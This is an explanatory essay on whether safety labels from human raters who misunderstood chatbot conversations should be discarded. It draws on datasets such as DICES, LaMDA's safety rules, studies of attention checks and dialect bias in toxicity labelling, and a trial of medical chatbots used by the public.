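# Should Safety Labels From Raters Who Misunderstood the Conversation Be Discarded?

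## How does a safety-rating task find out whether a rater understood the conversation?

Companies and researchers who build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to read chatbot conversations and judge the replies. A rater may give a reply a safety label of safe, unsafe or uncertain, or give a preference rating by choosing the best of two or more replies. Some raters click through without reading, and others read carefully but still misunderstand the conversation. Projects often have rules for spotting both kinds of rater, and they commonly discard those raters' labels. Whether this makes the remaining labels more accurate or mainly removes certain groups and opinions depends first on what the rules can detect.

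Developers use safety labels for training and evaluation. In training, they commonly use preference ratings to build a second model that predicts which reply people would choose, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with that model. Safety labels can supply examples of what to produce and what to avoid. In evaluation, developers count how often raters call a system's replies unsafe, or check an automated judge against human judgement. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), clinicians scored 375 pairs of user message and chatbot reply on a slider from 1 (safe and appropriate) to 10 (clearly harmful), and the researchers compared these scores with an AI judge's. One set of labels can be used for both training and evaluation. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) offers DIVE, a collection of safety ratings of AI-made images by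 a deliberately diverse group of raters, for both purposes.

### The rating task in DICES

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of ratings that documents the rating task in unusual detail. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Its conversations come from a set of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and none is longer than five turns. Raters see the conversation with the chatbot's last reply highlighted and judge that reply, with the earlier turns as context.

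Most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation. DICES-990, the larger of the two DICES sets, has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from raters in India and the United States. In DICES-350, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. Safety experts also gave each conversation a gold label, a label that a project treats as the correct answer.

The safety questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations, and the options are "No", "Yes" and "Unsure". A single "Yes" makes the rater's overall label unsafe. If there is no "Yes", a single "Unsure" makes the label unsure, and it is safe only if every answer is "No". Even a rater who understands everything, but has a 2% chance of ticking "Yes" by mistake on each of the 16 safety questions, would label more than a quarter of safe conversations unsafe. A rater who ticks "No"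 every time without reading would label every conversation safe, which would match about three in five of the ratings that DICES kept.

The task checks understanding in its first question, where raters say whether the whole conversation is in English, comprehensible, on a topic they are familiar with, or none of these. Language depends on the text, familiarity depends on the rater, and comprehensibility depends on both. If a rater finds a conversation incomprehensible, the answer alone doesn't reveal whether, for example, the text was garbled or the rater missed a joke in a dialect that a neighbour would have understood.

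With 123 raters per conversation, an analyst can better judge whether confusion comes from the text or the rater. If 5 raters find a conversation incomprehensible, the text is probably clear enough and those five have some difficulty of their own, but if 60 do, the text is more likely the problem. This comparison is hardly possible with three raters per conversation. The analyst can also check whether the same few people repeatedly report trouble across conversations.

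Another option is to use two separate questions. The annotation form for *ConvoLearn* (2026), a dataset of tutoring conversations, has one item on whether anything seemed off, with "confusing or unclear" among the boxes to tick, and another on how confident raters are in their ratings.

### Four kinds of signal

Much of the checking in rating tasks is meant to catch satisficing, which is giving an answer that will pass without the thought a considered answer needs. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991, taking the word from the economist Herbert Simon. On his account, a person who answers well works out what the question means, searches memory, forms a judgement from what turns up, and fits that judgement to the available options. A satisficer does these steps carelessly or skips the middle two. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder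 and as the person's ability or motivation falls.

Raters in DICES spent a median of 120 seconds on each conversation, so rating 350 of them would take nearly twelve hours. Reading people try to provoke a chatbot for that long would test anyone's motivation, and a rater who is careful in the first hour may well be settling for good-enough answers by the tenth.

An attention check is a question used only to test whether a rater is reading. The simplest kind, the instructed-response item, tells the rater which answer to select. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had people rate machine-written dialogues about violence against women and girls, and occasionally showed them a notice headed "ATTENTION CHECK" that asked them to flag one quoted line. An instructional manipulation check (IMC) hides an instruction in a longer text, telling the rater to answer in some unusual way. A pass is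 evidence that the rater read that item, but gives little indication of whether they caught any irony in the next one.

A comprehension check tests whether a rater understood the instructions or the material. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked people to judge how distressed Reddit users were, based on their posts. They first gave people ten practice posts with reference answers and excluded anyone who got too many wrong. The five annotators in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, also worked through examples with known answers, but they received the right answer and a written justification after each one, so the exercise also trained them. Because both exercises come before the real task, they can't show which of the real items a rater misread.

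A task can ask raters to report their own understanding, as the first question in DICES does. Aquilina and colleagues similarly collected a high-or-low confidence rating for every post. Self-report takes little effort to collect, and it applies to a particular item, which attention and comprehension checks rarely do. However, it misses raters who misread with complete confidence.

Raters' behaviour can also suggest whether they understood the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues calculated the share of conversations each rater finished in less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time. They also looked for raters who had given every conversation the same label, and removed 19 of the 123 raters on grounds like these. Giving every conversation the same label is hard to justify in a set built to be half safe and half unsafe. Speed is a weaker sign, because more than 40% of the conversations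 were benign, mostly banter that a practised reader may need little time to rate.

### Why a rater may seem not to have understood

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They trace bad labels to five sources. Error means the rater did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means the instructions do not determine an answer, and impossibility means the material does not contain enough information to determine one. Subjectivity means the answer depends on the rater's values or beliefs, and identity means the rater is not the kind of respondent the task called for. They list filtering out raters as a remedy only for error and identity.

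The interviewees mostly described raters who were tired or who judged a text by its keywords. Both problems are milder than the most obvious one, carelessness, which means answering without reading or thinking about the item.

Raters can also misunderstand a conversation's language even when they know the vocabulary. One veteran in the Reddit study insisted they were not in a crisis, then described going to sleep with clenched hands, unable to tell whether a heart attack or a spiral of post-traumatic stress was coming on. Fellow veterans rated the distress as moderate or worse, while outsiders rated it mild. The outsiders had presumably read every word, but they weren't used to picking up what veterans imply, or perhaps just lacked context, since Aquilina and colleagues told only the insiders which forum the posts came from. The overall difference was modest, with insiders' odds of agreeing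 with the community's own label 1.18 times those of outsiders. An unfamiliar topic can cause similar problems, as when a rater who has never heard of a drug or conspiracy theory has to say whether a reply about it contains misinformation.

Sometimes raters misunderstand because the conversation itself is unclear. Lyu and colleagues let raters flag lines that were garbled or wholly out of context. Without that option, confusion shows up as disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although widespread disagreement more likely points to unclear instructions or insufficient material.

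A badly built check can also fail careful raters. These false failures are more common when the wording is obscure or the "right" answer is a matter of judgement. The ten practice posts in the Reddit study carry some of this risk. The study set out to learn how mothers, veterans and other communities read distress differently, but the reference answers came from the first author and two computer science undergraduates. The researchers reduced the risk by picking posts on which all three coders were highly confident.

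A rater may also understand the item but refuse to answer as instructed, because the material is upsetting or because an instruction to tick a plainly wrong box looks like a trick. The record alone can't distinguish this rater from one who never read the item.

Finally, the rater may be an AI model, or a person pasting the text into one. Current models can easily follow an instruction to select "Mild", so they can pass an attention check. Estimates of how common AI responses are depend heavily on the detection method. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, recruited 851 people to talk with a chatbot. Their bot screening caught nobody, while attention checks cut the sample to 658. Aquilina and colleagues watched for people who selected and copied text, and flagged 38% of entrants at the screening stage, though some of those may have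 been looking up a word.

### What gets discarded, and at what threshold

A project can discard one rating, all of a rater's ratings, or the whole conversation. The Reddit study did all three. It dropped single ratings when the rater had copied the text, all ratings from raters who failed their attention checks, and any post with fewer than four insiders or fewer than four outsiders left to judge it, which happened to 2 of 1,200 posts. It also turned people away at the practice stage, which is easy to overlook because those people left no ratings to re-examine.

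Whether a task discards whole raters or individual ratings matters as much as which signal it uses. Removing 19 raters from DICES also removed their 6,650 conversation ratings, including any they had made with care. Dropping only the ratings where a rater reported trouble understanding would have removed far fewer. But it would have kept the raters who gave the same answer every time, since people who do not read the conversations have little reason to report difficulty.

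Thresholds vary considerably between studies. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people label hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Scattered among the comments were checks that specified which answers to select. The researchers call these instruction manipulation checks, but by the definitions above they are closer to instructed-response items.

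| Study | Grounds for dropping a rater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aquilina and colleagues | More than 3 of 10 practice posts wrong, or 2 of 3 attention checks failed | 9,587 ratings from 321 people |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Fewer than 80% of attention checks passed, or very low agreement with the other raters | 6 of 8 raters kept |
| Lyu and colleagues | More than 2 attention checks failed, or work left incomplete | 10 of 12 raters kept |

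These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many checks a rater faced. One of the TikTok raters passed two of three checks, or 67%, and was excluded. With only three checks, an 80% threshold requires a perfect score. If a careful person passes each check 95% of the time, and slips are independent, a rule that requires three out of three will exclude that person about 14% of the time. A rule that excludes raters only after two failures in three will do so less than 1% of the time, but it will also pass about one in four raters who choose at random among three labels. A fixed limit on failures, such as "more than two", gives the raters who do the most work the most chances to fail if checks are spread evenly through the work.

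The other exclusion from the TikTok study is harder to judge. This rater passed the attention checks but agreed very little with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The rater's average Cohen's kappa with them was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier trial, ten different raters had answered a single yes-or-no question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement as a group was only 0.175 on a related measure. Hakimi and colleagues concluded that the question was at fault and split it in two. They may have been right both to rewrite that question and to remove the later rater, but low agreement looks much the same whether it comes from a confusing question, a confused rater or a rater with different politics. The team had not screened its raters for political orientation, which it lists as a limitation.

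## What is a safety label meant to record, and does misunderstanding spoil it?

The outlying TikTok rater's labels may well be mistakes if the aim was to apply a fixed definition of hostility to immigrants. But if the aim was to learn how people in general read such comments, that rater's reading is part of what the labels were meant to record.

Harvey and colleagues put this in terms of measurement theory. Researchers should first define the concept they want to measure, then design a task that measures it. High agreement among raters can't replace a clear definition, because raters can all misinterpret the concept in the same way.

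A safety label can estimate at least three things: whether a reply breaks a written policy, what share of some population finds it unsafe, and how it would affect the people who read it. A rater's misunderstanding of the conversation matters differently for each.

### One reply, three targets

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has toothache and the two ordinary paracetamol tablets he took at noon haven't helped. The chatbot replies that he can take two more at four o'clock, "and up to eight in a day". The limit on the packet is eight tablets in 24 hours, so the advice is correct. One rater thinks "up to eight" means eight more after the first two, which would make ten, and labels the reply unsafe.

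A safety label may be meant to record whether the reply follows a policy, such as one that forbids recommending more than the packet allows. The reply complies with that policy, so the label is wrong, however sincere the rater was. Collecting more labels from people who misread the sentence in the same way would only make the wrong label look more certain.

Under another policy, the same label would be correct by accident. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists the rules that Google's researchers wrote for an early chatbot. These prohibit any advice about medical issues or drugs, so the reply would break them whatever the dose. A comprehension filter would then discard the confused rater's correct label and keep the wrong label from a rater who understood every word and found the advice sensible.

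Some of the LaMDA rules also depend on how readers react. They cover profanity that is "shocking", content that "lacks reasonable sensitivity" towards a tragedy, and opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement". It is hard to tell whether a reply breaks these rules without asking how people react to it, which is already close to the population target.

Suppose 1,000 adults see the toothache conversation. 150 of them misread the reply as "eight more" and call it unsafe, and another 50 read it correctly but call it unsafe because they think a chatbot shouldn't give out doses at all. The share who find the reply unsafe is 20%. Without the people who misread it, the share is 50 out of 850, or about 6%. A company that wants to know how the public will react to the reply as written needs the 20% and should keep the misreaders' labels, while one that wants to know what people think of chatbots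 giving dosage advice is better off with the 6%.

Even for the 20% figure, the count should include only misreadings that the population shares. A rater on the three-hundredth conversation of a job may misread a sentence that hardly anyone would misread at home, and that label reflects the rater's working conditions.

If the label is meant to record what the reply would do to readers, the misreading is the most valuable thing the raters have produced, because it is evidence that some people would come away believing they could take ten tablets. But a safety label is a bad way to record this hazard. Raters who think the reply allows ten tablets will label it "unsafe" only if they know that ten is too many. Those who don't know the limit will label it "safe", and they are the readers most likely to come to harm. In the data, their labels look the same as those from raters who read the reply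 correctly. To find the hazard, a project would have to ask raters how many tablets the man may take.

Projects often use safety labels to record both whether a reply breaks a policy and how different people see it. LaMDA's developers wrote a policy, deliberately recruited a diverse group of raters to apply it, and counted a reply as safe if, for each rule, at least two of three raters found no violation. This design makes it hard to tell whether a dissenting label is a mistake about the policy or one of the perspectives the developers wanted to include.

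### Replies that nobody can follow

Sometimes a rater can't understand a conversation because the reply itself makes no sense, and LaMDA's developers were inconsistent about whether such replies counted as unsafe. The definition they gave participants called a statement unsafe if it was "harmful, biased, misinformative, incomprehensible, or otherwise undesirable". People who were trying to provoke the chatbot clicked a thumbs-down button on unsafe replies, and "Incomprehensible" was one of the reasons they could choose. However, the written safety rules don't mention incomprehensibility, and the published totals for 48,348 replies have categories for harm, bias, misinformation and safe, but none for incomprehensible replies. A garbled reply was therefore unsafe under the definition, but the rules gave raters no grounds to mark it that way.

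Counting incomprehensible replies as unsafe makes most sense when the label is meant to record a reply's effect on readers, since someone who can't follow instructions for treating a burn may be in danger. A garbled joke is a bad reply, but it is safe under a policy that covers only harm, bias and misinformation.

For a separate task on groundedness, meaning whether reliable sources support factual claims, Thoppilan and colleagues first asked raters whether the conversation was understandable. Those who answered "No" then chose a reason, either that the conversation was nonsensical or that it was in a language other than English. Both reasons blame the text, so raters had no way to report that they simply lacked the knowledge to follow it. Raters who judged whether replies made sense were similarly told to choose "Does not make sense" when in doubt, so their own confusion counted against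 the chatbot.

The DICES conversations come from the same LaMDA collection, but the DICES form is better because the answer about comprehensibility doesn't count towards the overall safety label. A rater can therefore report confusion without calling the reply unsafe.

### Misreading pushes labels both ways

Raters who misread a conversation produce both false "safe" labels and false "unsafe" ones, so a project can't correct the labels by estimating a bias in one direction and subtracting it.

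False "safe" labels come from missed implications. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the invented example of a message to a 13-year-old: "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present, but it is a step in grooming if it comes from an adult stranger. None of the words is offensive, so a rater who loses track of who is speaking will probably label it safe in both cases. Coded insults are similar, since they sound ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the code.

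False "unsafe" labels come from taking irony literally, mistaking quotation for endorsement, and missing what a word means inside a community. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test of four automated systems on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group has adopted for its own use, as in "We fought hard for queer rights". The systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs. A human rater from outside the community may also have seen very little friendly use of these slurs.

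The best-known evidence on human raters concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. For tweets in African American English, "yes" answers fell from 42.5% in the first group to 33.1% in the second. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

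The labels also affected a classifier that the team trained on one widely used set of labelled tweets. It wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

The extra information probably corrected some raters who had misread the dialect. But raters who have just read a reminder about race may also hold back a "yes" to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Attitudes seem to matter too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, while raters' own race made no difference. Raters with such beliefs may understand a post correctly, in which case a comprehension check won't catch them.

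In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured errors in both directions. They collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and Asian people, with half of each post's ratings from members of the group and half from outsiders. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only insiders find a post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm.

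These terms assume that the insiders are right, and the study recorded who the raters were without measuring what they understood. One of its results also suggests that misreading doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers added machine-written comments before and after many of the posts to supply context. If outsiders had misjudged posts mainly because they lacked context, the comments should have brought them closer to insiders for every group discussed. But disagreement fell only for posts about Asian and Black people and rose for the other six groups. Added context can change a post's meaning as well as clarify it, so the test is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the disagreement would remain even if every rater understood the posts perfectly.

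When raters misread a dialect, a comprehension filter mostly removes people who don't know it well. Suppose 100 raters judge a friendly greeting in African American English, and 15 of them know the dialect well. All 15 label it safe. Of the other 85, 25 work out the meaning and label it safe, while 60 take it for abuse and label it unsafe, so the majority label is "unsafe". Removing raters who can't explain what the greeting means would exclude those 60 and leave 40 who all say "safe". This would reverse the majority label and raise the share of dialect speakers in the pool from 15% to 37.5%. The initial share is plausible, since 75% of workers in the pool Sap and colleagues used described themselves as white.

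It also helps to fix the problem before taking a majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate-speech dataset labelled by majority vote, reports that three later interventions failed to recover accuracy on contested posts.

All this depends on who writes the check. If the writers don't know the dialect, the same filter removes the 15 raters who understood the greeting best. Asking one community member to write the answer key may not be enough either. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters label posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low for all three slurs, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale interpreted like Cohen's kappa. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the exact figures don't generalise. Still,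 even educated insiders judging their own community's language often read the same post differently when they couldn't tell who had written it or why, so posts like that may have no correct answer for a check to test.

### Experts and the crowd in DICES

The gold labels in DICES-350 seem to offer a way to measure how much the crowd misunderstands. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert gold label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% (roughly 105 conversations), the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% (roughly 14) it was the other way round. If about half the conversations had an unsafe gold label, as the sampling plan suggests, then the crowd's majority label was safe for around 60% of the conversations the experts judged unsafe.

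Raters who missed implications would produce this lopsided pattern. So would raters who ticked "No" throughout, but Aroyo and colleagues had already removed them. Random slips would not produce it, because on this form they mostly make ratings stricter.

Different standards explain the pattern at least as well. The experts are in-house staff who define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, and a pool of five of them verified each gold label. They know that a chatbot promoting a brand or a celebrity can count as a violation. The crowd raters were asked about this too, but someone who sees nothing wrong with a chatbot praising a phone might tick "No" despite fully understanding the conversation. That label is still an error if labels are meant to record policy violations. The remedy would be to teach raters the policy, because a comprehension check would not catch this kind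 of error.

Majority voting widens the gap further. If 45 of the 104 remaining raters call a conversation unsafe and the rest call it safe, its majority label is "safe", even though nearly half the raters agreed with the expert.

The first question on the DICES form, which asks whether the conversation was comprehensible and its topic familiar, allows a better test. If misunderstanding explains the gap, raters who answered yes should agree with the experts more often than raters who answered no. If different standards explain it, both groups should agree with the experts about equally often. Anyone can run this comparison because the answers are in the public data, although raters who misunderstood a conversation may not realize it. Without such a test, the 30% is weak evidence of misunderstanding. More than half of about a hundred raters would have had to miss the same implication in each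 of 105 conversations, and it seems more likely that they were applying a looser standard than Google's safety staff.

Some crowd labels may be noise, reflecting neither a misreading nor a standard. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations and repeated the exercise four months later. Nineteen raters took part both times, and eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. Ten contradictions are few when every conversation comes with 25 questions, but one rater had 3,199, too many to reflect a settled view about safety. Repeating items helps to tell an unusual opinion from noise, since a person with a real minority view should mostly give the same answer twice. It is less help in telling that opinion from a firm misreading, which should also produce consistent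 answers. Few researchers try it, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported this kind of consistency.

In the same experiment, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were close to even for about a quarter of the conversations. A normal project can miss this disagreement, because three raters drawn from an evenly split crowd will all agree one time in four. The project will then record a clear label for a conversation on which people are divided.

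### Confused raters and confused users

The case for keeping misreadings as evidence of a hazard rests on the idea that users also misread chatbots, and that this does harm. In a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

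When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

Part of the loss happened before the chatbot gave any advice. In 16 of 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So in about half or more of those conversations, the user saw a relevant condition but left it out of the answer. A chatbot typically suggested about two conditions, only about a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking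 the right ones.

Some users may have understood the suggestion and disbelieved it, or preferred another, so this doesn't prove that they misread it. But it shows that a reply can contain the right information and still not help its reader, and a safety label on the text probably wouldn't record that. A rater reading those transcripts would usually have found a relevant condition mentioned and seen little reason to object. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the information a chatbot can provide and what people take from it.

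A good objection to using confused raters as a warning about confused users is that the two are in very different positions. A user asked the question, knows the background and cares about the answer. If a sentence is unclear, the user can ask what it means, and some participants in the trial did steer a chatbot away from its mistakes. A rater is reading a stranger's conversation, often one written to provoke the chatbot, and can't ask anything. This suggests that raters will misread more than users do. But a user may also be frightened, in pain or hoping for a particular answer, and a rater is not. The rate of misreading among users could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among raters.

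The trial also shows that a plausible substitute for real people can be a poor guide to how they perform. Bean and colleagues repeated it with AI models playing the patients in the same scenarios with the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores gave no indication of which scenarios real people would find hard. Human raters may be better substitutes, but the trial didn't test them. Even its participants were acting out an illness, without the urgency of real symptoms.

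A rater's misreading is still useful because it suggests that the reply may be unclear. If several raters think the reply allows the man with toothache to take ten tablets, that is reason enough to reword it, or to show it to people who have toothache and ask how many they would take. But the share of raters who misread the reply is not an estimate of how many people with toothache would take ten.

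## How well do checks separate careful raters from careless ones?

Attention checks are supposed to identify people who never read the reply they are labeling. A project has no good reason to keep those people's labels, though it may have good reason to keep labels from people who misread the reply. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from online surveys, which recruit from many of the same pools of paid workers as rating projects but usually last minutes rather than hours.

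### What a failure reveals

*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) examines checks from online experiments by four American university laboratories. Examples include an instructed-response item, an instructional manipulation check (IMC) and a factual question about the material.

The instructed-response item asked people to select "Slightly disagree" on a seven-point scale, supposedly to confirm that their computer was working properly with the researchers'. Anyone who failed either didn't read the instruction or chose not to follow it. But a person clicking at random would pass one time in seven, and someone making the minimum effort could pass by reading only that sentence.

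The IMC appeared to ask which activities people do most often, with options such as watching television and cooking. Near the end of an introduction of almost a hundred words, an instruction told people to leave those options blank, tick only "Other" and write in the box that they had read the instructions. Someone who skims the introduction and ticks "Cooking food" fails the check, but may have answered honestly about cooking. Similarly, a rater who skims guidelines they have seen many times may still read every conversation.

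The factual question followed an experiment about bonuses for referring friends to an email service. People had read a scenario in which either they or a friend sent the invitations, and they had to say who sent them. Of these examples, this question is the closest to what a safety-rating project needs, because it tests whether people took in the material. But it has only two options, so a guesser passes half the time. A careful reader may also fail by forgetting a detail. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for the research company CloudResearch, make this objection to a question about the number of oranges in an earlier story. They recommend asking about important material right after people have read it.

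After the toothache conversation, for example, a project could ask raters how many tablets the man had already taken. A rater who answers "none" has missed something important. But a factual question tests only one fact, so a rater who correctly answers "two" could still think the chatbot is allowing him eight more.

### How many people fail

*Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues, 2019) reports that as many as 40% of respondents failed the checks in a 2014 study by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances. Lundmark and colleagues also found a failure rate of about 40% across 66 experiments, where 77,089 of 194,433 people failed. The pass rate was 34% in one experiment and 87% in another. They had to leave out the other 34 of their 100 experiments because the laboratory responsible for them had deleted the data of everyone who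 failed.

*Comparing respondents who passed versus failed an Instructional Manipulation Check* (Rubio Juan and Revilla, 2021) examines a 2019 Spanish survey on climate policy in which nearly 58% of people failed such a check. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to answer questionnaires. An earlier paper by Rubio and Revilla, *Support for Mitigation and Adaptation Climate Change Policies*, analysed the answers of 2,290 respondents without using the check. Excluding everyone who failed would have left fewer than 1,000.

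Some checks catch almost nobody. In *How Well Do Attention Checks Identify Fraudulent Online Responses* (Geisen and Poole, 2022), 3,708 members of five online panels took a roughly seven-minute survey with one of four checks or none. Only 1.1% of those asked to write the word "Purple" failed, as did 1.6% of those asked to pick out a vegetable.

These studies used different people as well as different checks, so the spread can't be attributed to either alone. Berinsky and colleagues avoided that problem by giving eight checks to the same 2,526 Americans. Four were stand-alone questions with a hidden instruction, and 42% to 75% of people failed each one. The other four were short statements, such as "Two is greater than one", placed in grids of opinion questions, and 10% to 39% failed each of those. The same sample can therefore look mostly careless or mostly careful depending on which check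 a researcher uses.

### Why one check is a noisy measure

Berinsky and colleagues treat attentiveness as something people have more or less of, and each check as an imperfect test of it. In their model, the probability that a person passes a check is

Pr(pass) = Φ(βθ − α)

Here θ is the person's attentiveness, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. α is the check's difficulty, and β measures how strongly passing depends on attentiveness. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

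A hard check might have β = 1 and α = 0.5, numbers chosen only for illustration. A person one standard deviation above average, who is more attentive than 84% of people, passes it with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, and so fails nearly a third of the time. An easy check might have the same β and α = −1. The same person fails it only 2% of the time, but someone one standard deviation below average passes it half the time. A single result from either check is therefore weak evidence of how attentive a person is.

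In this model, the information a check provides about a person is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is that person's chance of passing. It is greatest when p is one half, because a check that someone is almost certain to pass or fail reveals little about them. Hard checks are therefore best at separating fairly attentive raters from very attentive ones, and easy checks are best at finding the least attentive. A trick question that most people fail is of little use for removing only the raters who don't read at all.

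Berinsky and colleagues recommend four checks: two stand-alone questions and two items in grids. They tested several combinations of checks against other signs of attention in the survey. One test used questions about economic policy, most with the liberal answer at the low end of the scale and one with it at the high end. Attentive people's answers to two questions should correlate at about +0.5 when the scales run the same way and −0.5 when one is reversed, a difference of −1. In the fifth of the sample that did worst across all eight checks, the difference was −0.03, as if people hadn't noticed which way the scale ran. It was −0.47 in the next fifth and −0.92 in the top fifth.

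The four recommended checks distinguished the worst fifth nearly as well as all eight did, but four checks of a single kind did worse. In a separate test, based on a well-known experiment about how wording affects choices, researchers using only one kind of check would have had to drop at least 40% of the sample to separate inattentive people clearly from the rest.

This is good evidence that a short set of checks can find people who are barely reading. It is less clear that the trait these checks measure is attention. Berinsky and colleagues found that a single underlying trait accounted reasonably well for which checks people passed, but reading skill or willingness to follow odd instructions could produce some of the same pattern. They also wrote their advice for surveys of 10 to 20 minutes. Four checks at the start of a twelve-hour rating job would reveal little about the tenth hour,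 and adding more has its own drawback. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* warns that heavy use of absurd items, such as "All my friends are aliens", might confuse attentive people.

### Careful people who fail

People who fail a check tend to be more careless. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (Gummer, Roßmann and Silber, 2021) found that people who failed an instructed-response item were also more likely to rush through the survey, skip questions, contradict themselves and give the same answer to every item in a grid. But this is a difference between groups, and many individuals fail for reasons other than carelessness.

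Some people who fail a check have tried hard but misunderstood it. Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022), in *Do Instructional Manipulation Checks Measure Inattention or Miscomprehension*, tracked people's eyes as they read two instructional manipulation checks (IMCs). All 21 participants passed the short one, and six failed the long one. Some of those six had put more effort into it, which points to misunderstanding. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an IMC can detect misunderstanding instead of inattention. A rater who is confused by an instruction to ignore the question may still understand an ordinary conversation, which seldom contains hidden instructions of that kind.

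Others understand the item but disagree with its author about the answer. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through such checks and found that they occasionally had valid reasons for supposedly careless answers. Rosenzweig and colleagues describe some of these reasons. People who agreed that they were "paid biweekly by leprechauns" explained that they were paid every two weeks, though not by leprechauns. Others expressed interest in "parabanjology", an invented subject, because it sounded interesting and they didn't want to rule it out.

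Curran and Hauser found that such answers were much more common for some items than for others, and that items written as checks generally worked better than borrowed or improvised ones. A safety project that improvises its checks can easily have the same problem. If it plants a reply that allows twelve paracetamol tablets a day and expects everyone to mark it unsafe, a careful rater who doesn't know the limit will fail the check.

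The layout of a check can matter as much as its wording. The polling company YouGov asked people how interested they were in politics and told them to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested". It randomly varied whether a line break separated the instruction from the question. Removing the break raised the chance of passing by about 7 percentage points.

Random assignment should have made the groups about equally attentive, so the blank line itself caused failures. The likely reason is that a break can push part of the text off a phone screen, and 61% of respondents were on phones. YouGov found that the break mattered more on small screens, although it hadn't planned that analysis in advance. In a pool of 100 similar raters, a formatting choice like this could decide whether seven keep their jobs.

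YouGov also found that a check about five and a half minutes into the survey had a pass rate about 7 points higher than one at 30 seconds, although it had expected people to do worse as they got tired. Perhaps some impatient people had already quit, or the others had settled into the task. Either way, failing a check in the first minute may not reliably predict how someone will work afterwards.

Respondents can fail a check that asks for two answers by giving only one. The pollster Morning Consult reports in *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys* that more than half of respondents failed one such check, but many of those who failed had selected one of the two requested answers, so they had evidently read at least part of the instruction.

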